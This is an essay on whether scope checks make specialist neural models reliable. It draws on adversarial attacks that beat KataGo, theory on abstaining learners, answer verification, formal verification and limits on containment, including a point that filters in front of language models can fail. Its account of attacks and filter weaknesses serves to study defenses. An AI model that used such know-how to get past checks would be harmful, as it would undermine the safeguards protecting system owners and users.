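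The theorem does not directly cover the cyclic attack, because it concerns small changes that should leave the right answer the same, and in Go a single stone can decide whether a ring lives or dies. But a similar difficulty arises, since a check that accepts safe rings and refuses endangered ones has to tell them apart, which KataGo cannot do reliably. A check that refuses all large rings avoids this difficulty, but it also refuses the safe ones. That could be a good trade-off in Go, where large rings are rare, but someone has to know already that rings are the problem.

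Computing power matters as well. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every classification task that is learnable within certain limits has at least one of an attack that works against every defender with much less computing power, roughly the square root of the attacker's, and a defense that holds against every attacker at the same disadvantage. The defense may either answer correctly or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones. The guarantees are weak, however. With one choice of settings, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rates counts as noticeable.

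For some tasks with many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues also prove that a defender who computes more after seeing the input can succeed where every fixed model fails. The proof uses specially constructed tasks and relies on cryptographic assumptions. KataGo also computes after seeing the input when it searches, but the theorem can't be used to predict how much this should help in Go. Even with very long searches, KataGo lost most of its games to the original cyclic attack.

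*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also relies on cryptographic assumptions. It shows that recognizing harmful prompts can be computationally very hard for filters separate from the language model. This is only an analogy for Go, where nobody has shown that recognizing a dangerous ring is that hard.

### Guarantees from a batch of inputs

Some learning methods can guarantee few errors on inputs of any kind if they are allowed to abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers yes-or-no questions. The learner gets $n$ training examples with correct answers, then a batch of $n$ test inputs without answers. An attacker who knows everything about the trained model may replace any of the test inputs. The learner sees the whole batch before deciding which inputs to refuse.

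The learner needs the batch to detect when a suspicious input keeps coming up. If a developer instead fixes the scope check in advance, an attacker who finds one accepted input that the model gets wrong can submit it every time.

The learner works with a fixed class of possible rules that includes the correct one. Its method, called Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Choose a rule that fits all the training examples.
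2. Look for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on a substantial share of the accepted test inputs.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search.

The correct rule always fits the training examples, and it disagrees with the chosen rule wherever the chosen rule is wrong. The search therefore continues as long as the chosen rule makes many mistakes on the accepted inputs, and few mistakes can remain when it ends. The method also refuses few ordinary inputs, because it never refuses a training example and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

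With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and the same limit applies to the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

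For a simple class with $d = 10$, lowering the limit to 10 percent takes about 32,000 training examples and as many test inputs. A large neural network's VC dimension can be in the millions. With $d$ at one million, the same limit would take nearly 7 billion of each, whereas KataGo's first main run produced about 241 million training samples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do much better.

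Other assumptions are also hard to meet. Step 2 requires finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. The training answers also have to be correct, but nobody knows the best move in most Go positions. If even the best rule in the class gets a share $\eta$ of inputs wrong, the combined rate of errors and refusals may be on the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is around 10 percent when $\eta$ is 1 percent.

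A Go program also can't wait for thousands of positions before it moves. A server could review each day's games afterward, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for filters that look for offensive images. That might reveal an attack someone was using repeatedly. But a 10 percent limit on mistakes allows 3,200 of them in 32,000 positions, and one mistake is enough to lose a game.

In a small experiment on handwritten letters, an attacker repeatedly submitted letters that the classifier had misread. In a second, the test set mixed capitals with the lowercase letters used in training. In both, a version of the method that needs no labels achieved high accuracy and mostly refused the attacker's letters or the capitals. The idea can therefore work outside the proof, though this task is much easier than Go.

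### What knowing the generator buys

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can add any number of others. The learner sees the correct answer after each answer or refusal. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but a refusal counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

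A simple example shows why knowing the distribution helps. Suppose that each ordinary input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" above some unknown cutoff. The answers seen so far confine the cutoff to a gap. The learner knows the answer for any input outside the gap. An input inside the gap splits it in two, and the learner gives the answer that would put the cutoff in the larger part. If that answer is wrong, the cutoff is in the smaller part, so each mistake cuts the gap at least in half.

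After 20 mistakes, the gap is less than a millionth wide, and the learner can refuse everything inside it. It should then refuse fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs on average. The attacker can inject any number of inputs into the gap without causing another mistake. A learner that had to answer every input could keep making mistakes indefinitely.

Without knowing the distribution, the learner could not determine when the gap was safe to ignore. Even a very narrow gap might contain many ordinary inputs, and the attacker's injections make it hard to estimate how many.

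For general classes of rules with a known distribution, Goel and colleagues gave a method whose total error over $T$ inputs grows in proportion to $d^2 \log T$. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this. Their method makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and, on average, refuses at most two ordinary inputs. With $d = 10$ and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker injects and even if the attacker adapts to the learner's earlier answers.

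When the distribution is unknown, the total error is much higher. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that an error on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ can be unavoidable even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for all classes with a finite VC dimension, against attackers who fix their inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff between mistakes and needless refusals against such attackers. When the learner balances the two, both are on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$.

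The gap between the two cases widens as the number of inputs grows. With $d = 10$ and a trillion inputs, the limit for a known distribution is about 960 mistakes. For an unknown one, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3.2 million, ignoring constant factors. Adaptive attackers are even harder to handle when the distribution is unknown, and the best current guarantees against them require further restrictions on the class of rules.

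A specialist model with a fixed data generator has a known input distribution, as the method requires, which is an advantage over a model trained on text from the internet. But the method also has to keep track of every rule that fits the answers so far and calculate how much those rules disagree on fresh inputs from the generator. This is easy when each rule is a cutoff on a line, but nobody knows how to do it exactly for all the weight settings of a deep network.

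The guarantees also depend on learning from every mistake. A frozen network behind a fixed scope check can keep making the same mistake, as KataGo did in these experiments. Learning from mistakes also requires a source of correct answers. In Go, the players learn who won but not which move was right. For an adder, a few lines of ordinary code can supply the right answer, but that code makes the network unnecessary.

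Blanchard and colleagues give the better-fitting example of a computer processor, which often predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. It can also abstain by waiting. The processor soon gets the correct answer without extra work, and a wrong prediction wastes only a little computation.

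## The argument for scope checking as a safety measure, premise by premise

The case for using a scope check to make a specialist model reliable has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The specialist rarely errs on inputs from its data generator.
2. The scope check admits only inputs that the generator could produce.
3. Therefore, the specialist rarely errs on the inputs that the check admits.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because "rarely" describes an average over the inputs that the generator draws in the first premise, but over the inputs that people submit in the conclusion. The check limits which inputs people can submit, but not how often they submit each one.

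Both premises hold for the imaginary ten-digit adder that fails only on sums with full-length carries, yet someone who submits only those sums gets a wrong answer every time. KataGo is a real example. It plays superbly in ordinary games but lost nearly every game to the cyclic adversary.

The argument needs another premise about who chooses the inputs. Developers could avoid the problem by proving that the model is right on every input the scope check admits, by letting only the generator choose inputs, or by claiming reliability only in settings without an attacker.

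### Proving the first premise for every input

If a model meets its standard on everything its generator could produce, it no longer matters who chooses the inputs. The scope check is then useful because it keeps out inputs that the proof does not cover.

A five-digit adder is small enough to test on every possible problem. Testing all ten billion takes a few hours, and if some fail, the developers can have the check refuse those too, so that the adder correctly answers every problem the check lets through. A list recording which problems to refuse would take up 1.25 gigabytes, at one bit per problem.

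Nobody can do the same for Go. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo must have weak spots because Go is too complex for perfect play. Developers can still guarantee narrower properties. For example, the patch against early passing works in every position because ordinary code enforces it, but it rules out only that mistake.

### Letting only the generator choose

If a model's inputs come straight from its input generator, its error rate is by definition the average error over that generator's inputs. That average is useful for a simulation that draws its own random inputs, but not for someone with a particular question. It also stops applying if people can choose which draws to use. If the average error is one in a million, someone who can keep discarding inputs will find one the model gets wrong after about a million draws.

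For a few tasks, software can disguise a particular question as a random one. *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) describes how this works for discrete logarithms. Take a prime number $q$ and a number $g$ whose powers, divided by $q$, leave every remainder from 1 to $q-1$. The discrete logarithm of $b$ is the exponent $x$ for which $g^x$ leaves the remainder $b$. Instead of asking the model about $b$, the software picks a random exponent $r$ and asks about

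$$b\,g^{r} \bmod q$$

which is equally likely to be any of the possible remainders. Subtracting $r$ from the model's answer gives the logarithm of $b$.

For example, let $q = 11$, $g = 2$ and $b = 9$. If $r$ is 7, $2^7$ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, and $9 \times 7 = 63$ leaves 8. The model outputs 3, because $2^3 = 8$. Subtracting 7 gives −4, which is the same as 6 because the remainders repeat every ten exponents. The answer is correct, since $2^6 = 64$ leaves a remainder of 9.

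A model that is right on 90 percent of inputs now has a 90 percent chance of being right on any $b$, even one an attacker picked, because the attacker does not control $r$. The software can also check each answer by raising $g$ to that power, and try again with a new $r$ if the answer is wrong. The chance of five failures in a row is one in 100,000.

Disguising the input has to be easier than the task itself. For discrete logarithms, the disguise takes only some multiplication, while nobody has published a fast way to find the logarithms on an ordinary computer when $q$ is large. One could disguise a sum by adding random numbers to both parts, but code that can do that can already add, so the neural adder would be unnecessary. In Go, nobody knows how to turn a given position into a random one with the same best move. Rotations and reflections preserve the best move, but there are only eight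 of them, and a ring of stones is still a ring in all eight.

### Leaving attackers out of the conclusion

A weaker conclusion is that the specialist rarely errs when people choose inputs without regard to where it fails. This follows from the premises as long as no input is far more common in use than in the generator's output.

It is a fair description of how most people use KataGo. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Top-level tournaments produce a notable one only every few years, and it usually makes the Go news. Players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. The weaknesses are therefore unlikely to affect an amateur who reviews ordinary games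 with KataGo.

But inputs can end up concentrated on a model's errors without anyone intending harm. Suppose a network estimates the strength of bridge designs and wrongly rates one random design in 100,000 as exceptionally strong. An engineer has a program generate a million random designs and keep the one with the highest rating. The network will have badly overrated about ten of them, and the program will probably pick one of those ten. Searching for a high score selects for the network's errors, as an attacker would, even though every design came from the generator, the engineer was honest, and the network's average error was tiny.

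### Whether Go is a fair test

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses for KataGo, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. They ran these tests to address the objection that nobody built these Go programs to withstand attack, which they agree was true of the original KataGo. They also consider Go unusually favorable to a defender because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has a limited number of legal moves each turn, and the game doesn't force a trade-off between playing well and resisting attacks.

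Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit, but they concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Networks that play chess, integrate functions and interpret rendered scenes have failed too, so the problem is probably not peculiar to Go. But nobody has attacked a superhuman Go program trained from the start with a method designed to make it unexploitable, so the objection has not been fully answered.

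Another objection is that most specialists have no opponent. A network that sorts parts in a factory does not face anyone who profits from its mistakes. That is a good reason to claim reliability only where there is no attacker, but the owner then has to know that there is none. In automated trading, other traders stand to gain from a program's mistakes, and Wang and colleagues mention it as a system where failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences.

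The attacks also needed a great many queries, so keeping a network private and limiting queries could make it impractical to train an adversary against it. But people have beaten private Go programs with a method first discovered on KataGo. Limiting queries therefore does not help if the attacker can practice on a similar public model.

Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued about whether humans deserve credit for such wins. One found the post's framing misleading because the strategy came from a training run with a large computing budget. The post's author replied that a chess player who prepares with a computer still gets credit for the win. The cost of finding a new attack matters more to the owner of a Go program because it determines how many people could find one, although using a published attack costs almost nothing.

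Wang and colleagues conclude that making a system more capable does not always make it robust enough, but they think it plausible that much more training on attacks could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues tried more such training and conclude that attackers have the advantage, and that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in less well-defined applications. The post, written before those experiments, left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training would fix or a "huge field of miscalibrations." The gift attack and the succession of new rings are evidence against there being only one or two bugs.

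The reliability argument is supposed to hold for any accurate specialist with a good scope check, so KataGo alone is enough to refute it, even though it is debatable whether the result from Go extends to other applications.

### The containment argument

The scope check blocks requests outside the task, and the model can produce only the kind of output the task requires, so nobody can use it for anything else. This argument for containment does not depend on the model's accuracy, so it applies even to an adder that gets every sum wrong.

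In all the attacks on KataGo, the program only placed stones or passed. This is consistent with the containment argument but adds almost no support to it, because the attacks had no way to make KataGo do anything else and the attackers were only trying to win at Go. The good evidence for containment is the program's design, in which the software around the network turns its output into a move, as anyone can confirm by reading the code.

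Containment also prevents fewer harms than it may seem to. A trading program that can only buy, sell or hold cannot write malware, but it can still lose a lot of money. And some narrow tasks are dangerous in themselves. A model that found discrete logarithms for very large primes would only take in and put out numbers, but its owner could use it to break some of the encryption that protects private messages.

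People can also translate one task into another. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, trained networks to compare two database queries and decide whether the results of one always include the results of the other. This task is NP-complete, so a fast program can rewrite a wide range of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, as questions of this kind. Each answer is only yes or no, but a series of answers could determine a whole timetable. A scope check that tested only whether the input was a well-formed pair of queries would admit all these questions. A trained network might well answer them badly, but then its inaccuracy, rather than the scope check, would limit what people could use it for.

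A specialist like KataGo is contained mostly by its narrow range of outputs. When a scope check stands in front of a general language model, containment depends almost entirely on the check, because the model can output any text.

### Checking the answer

Since a scope check alone can't make a model reliable, developers may want to add something to it. The main options have different requirements:

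| Addition | What it can guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Every answer it passes is right | A practical way to recognize a right answer |
| Exhaustive table | The answer to every input in a small domain is right | Enough time and storage to solve them all |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a range | A precise property and a manageable network |
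| Fallback | Refused inputs still get an answer | Another system or a person who can handle them |

Integration is well suited to answer checking. When the network studied by Welleck and colleagues integrated 17 cos(83*x*), it answered sin(83*x*)/17. The derivative of that answer is

$$\frac{83}{17}\cos(83x)$$

which does not match the problem, so a check would refuse it. As long as the checking software is correct, every answer that passes is right, no matter who chose the problem. An attacker can still make the system refuse to answer, but cannot make it give a wrong answer.

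But the check does not supply correct answers. If the network generates several candidates, the software can test each and keep one that works. Welleck and colleagues found that this reduced the failure rate on simple exponentials from about 30 percent with one candidate to 15 percent with 50 and 3 percent with 500. On sums of two powers, 50 candidates reduced it only from 85 to 71 percent. Checking one candidate for each of 3,000 problems took about five minutes, and checking 50 took over two hours.

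Using several networks can help more than taking many guesses from one. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues, 2021) combined several integration networks and checked their answers by differentiating them. The share of correct answers rose from 98.80 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell by more than four-fifths.

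*AlphaIntegrator* (2024) describes a transformer that guides a search for a step-by-step integration proof. The search examined an average of 12.9 points per solved integral, compared with 25.6 for the algebra program SymPy. If ordinary code allows only valid steps, a poor choice by the transformer wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong integral.

Checks can also run out of time. Welleck and colleagues counted such cases as correct so as not to overstate the network's failures, but a safety check has to refuse them. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, did count them as failures. They trained transformers to find Lyapunov functions, which are formulas that prove a changing system is stable. If $x$ is the system's state and $f(x)$ is its rate of change, the function $V$ must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away,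 and never increase as the system moves:

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0$$

For a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its size, $f(x) = -x$, the function $V(x) = x^2$ works because it changes at a rate of $-2x^2$. Nobody knows a general way to find such functions, but software can often check a proposed one. Given functions known to be correct, one checker confirmed 82.6 percent within ten minutes and 94.1 percent within an hour. It timed out on the rest but rejected none.

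Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, developed a general theory of answer checking. In their scheme, the model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, a simple program written by people, that the answer is right. For every input, every wrong answer and every possible way of arguing for it, the verifier must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}] \le s$$

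where $s$ is small. The model only has to do well on average. If it convinces the verifier on a share $\beta$ of random inputs, at least $\beta - s$ of its answers are right. An attacker can look for inputs on which the model fails to convince the verifier, but no choice of input makes a wrong answer likely to pass.

To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The verifier can confirm that 18 divides both numbers and that

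$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. Checking this takes a few multiplications, and a wrong answer never passes.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a harder case, in which a person reviews the model's answer and may make mistakes. The guarantee then depends on how reliable the reviewer is.

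Nobody has a comparable check for Go moves. Proving that a move wins would require finding a good response to every possible reply until the end of the game. That might be practical for a small fight in a corner but not for a whole board.

### Why a generator may not be able to solve a given problem

An adder's data generator can work out the answer to any sum. Other generators know the answers only to problems they created themselves.

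Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, needed millions of integrals with correct answers. One of their methods, backward generation, starts from the answer. The program might write down $x\sin x$ at random and differentiate it to get

$$\sin x + x\cos x$$

It then stores this formula as the problem and $x \sin x$ as its integral. Differentiation follows fixed rules that always work, so this is fast and reliable. But if someone else supplies a formula to integrate, the generator can't run those rules in reverse. It can only keep creating problems and check whether one matches. Some formulas, such as $e^{x^2}$, have no integral that can be written with the usual functions.

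Starting from answers also affects which problems appear. The integral of $x^3\sin x$ is

$$-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x$$

which a random generator is very unlikely to write down, so this simple problem would hardly ever come up. In Lample and Charton's data, the problems from backward generation averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. When they instead drew random problems and kept the ones that an algebra program could solve, the problems averaged 19 symbols and the answers 50. A network trained only on the second kind got just 17.2 percent of the first kind right, according to *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023).

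Alfarano and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They chose a random Lyapunov function and built a stable system around it. Their networks solved 99 percent of new problems made this way, but only 10 to 13 percent of randomly generated systems with no known answer. Some of those systems may have no Lyapunov function, so the unsolved ones are not necessarily all failures. Existing software solved only 2.1 percent of the polynomial ones. Still, the 99 percent figure does not establish the networks' accuracy on stable systems in general, because it was measured on problems built to have a certain kind of answer.

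Backward generation also makes the second premise of the reliability argument hard to satisfy. An exact support check would have to determine whether a given formula is the derivative of an expression the generator could have produced, which can be as hard as solving the integral. Developers can therefore know exactly how a generator works and still have no practical way to test whether an input is in its support.

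Yehuda and colleagues prove that some gaps are unavoidable. Their theorem covers the hardest yes-or-no problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. No fast program can generate every instance of such a problem with its right answer unless every "no" also has a short proof, which most researchers doubt.

A fast generator makes a limited number of random choices for each example. Anyone who knows those choices can rerun the generator and confirm that it produces the same problem with the same answer, so the list of choices is a short proof of the answer. If the generator could produce every problem whose answer is "no," every such problem would have a short proof.

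Yehuda and colleagues' networks for comparing database queries were 94.2 percent accurate on new examples from their own generator. Accuracy fell on the set of all 537,477,120 pairs of queries with two conditions each, where always answering "no" would have scored above 90 percent. It fell further on random pairs of much longer queries.

### Tables for small domains

Yehuda and colleagues used a conventional solver to label all 537 million short pairs so that they could test the networks on every one. Such a list is more reliable than any network trained on part of it. A system can look up the answer, and the scope check only has to confirm that the question is on the list.

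Chess programs do this for endgames. To build a table for, say, a king and rook against a king, a program first lists every arrangement of the pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backward, marking a position as a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats this until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws. Programmers have built complete tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. These tables cover more than 400 trillion positions.

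Even a perfect endgame table is correct only under the rules it assumes. Many older tables were built without the rule that a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some positions they list as wins are draws in a real game. Commonly used tables also leave out positions where castling is still possible, so a scope check for an endgame table has to check castling rights as well as the number of pieces.

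### Formal verification over a bounded range

Many domains are too large for a table, and some are infinite because the inputs are measurements like speed and distance. Formal verification can sometimes prove a property for a whole range of such inputs at once by calculating the limits of what the network can output.

As an invented example, take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

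$$y = \max(0,\,2x) - \max(0,\,2x-1)$$

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Splitting the range of $x$ in half gives a tighter one. When $x$ is at most 0.5, the second term is 0, so $y = 2x$, which is at most 1. When $x$ is larger, the second term is $2x - 1$, so $y = 2x - (2x - 1) = 1$. Together, the two cases prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

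Each unit of this type can be on or off, so 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. Verification programs have to rule out most of these combinations in large groups.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Its developers compressed a very large table of recommendations into 45 small networks, each with 300 such units and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved several properties of these networks. One was that, within stated limits, a network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The program also found an input that violated another property.

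Verification of this kind is easy to combine with a scope check, because the proof covers a range for each measurement and a few comparisons can confirm that an input is within those ranges. But the guarantee covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a network recommends a right turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision.

A proof can also apply to a single answer instead of the whole network. For some of the functions their transformers generated, Alfarano and colleagues used a checker that proves the Lyapunov conditions throughout a chosen ball around the resting point. That is enough for a robot that only needs to recover from small pushes, but not for a system that may start far outside the ball.

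Larger specialists are harder to verify. The 2026 experiments on chess models and rendered scenes searched for failures but did not prove that none remained. For the chess models, the property to prove would at least be easy to state, since every predicted move should be legal. But nobody can write down which moves are good in every Go position, so there is no complete property to prove for KataGo, even before considering its search.

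### What to do with refused inputs

Any check that refuses inputs needs a fallback, which helps only if it tends to get right what the first system gets wrong. The fallback could be a conventional algebra program for an integral or a person for a Go position. Another Go program would be a poor choice for a position with a ring of stones, because many Go programs share KataGo's weakness.

It also has to cope with the number of refusals, which an attacker can increase. Suppose that a network and its answer check take 0.1 seconds and refuse 1 percent of ordinary problems, and that the fallback takes 10 seconds. The average time per problem is

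$$0.1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

An attacker who submits only problems that the network gets wrong raises this to 10.1 seconds, about 50 times as long. The answers are still right, but a service with just enough computers for ordinary demand would soon fall behind. If the fallback is a person, even a few hundred such problems could be too many. The owner can limit how many problems each user submits, or buy enough capacity to run the fallback on everything. With that much capacity, the network still saves time but is no longer essential.
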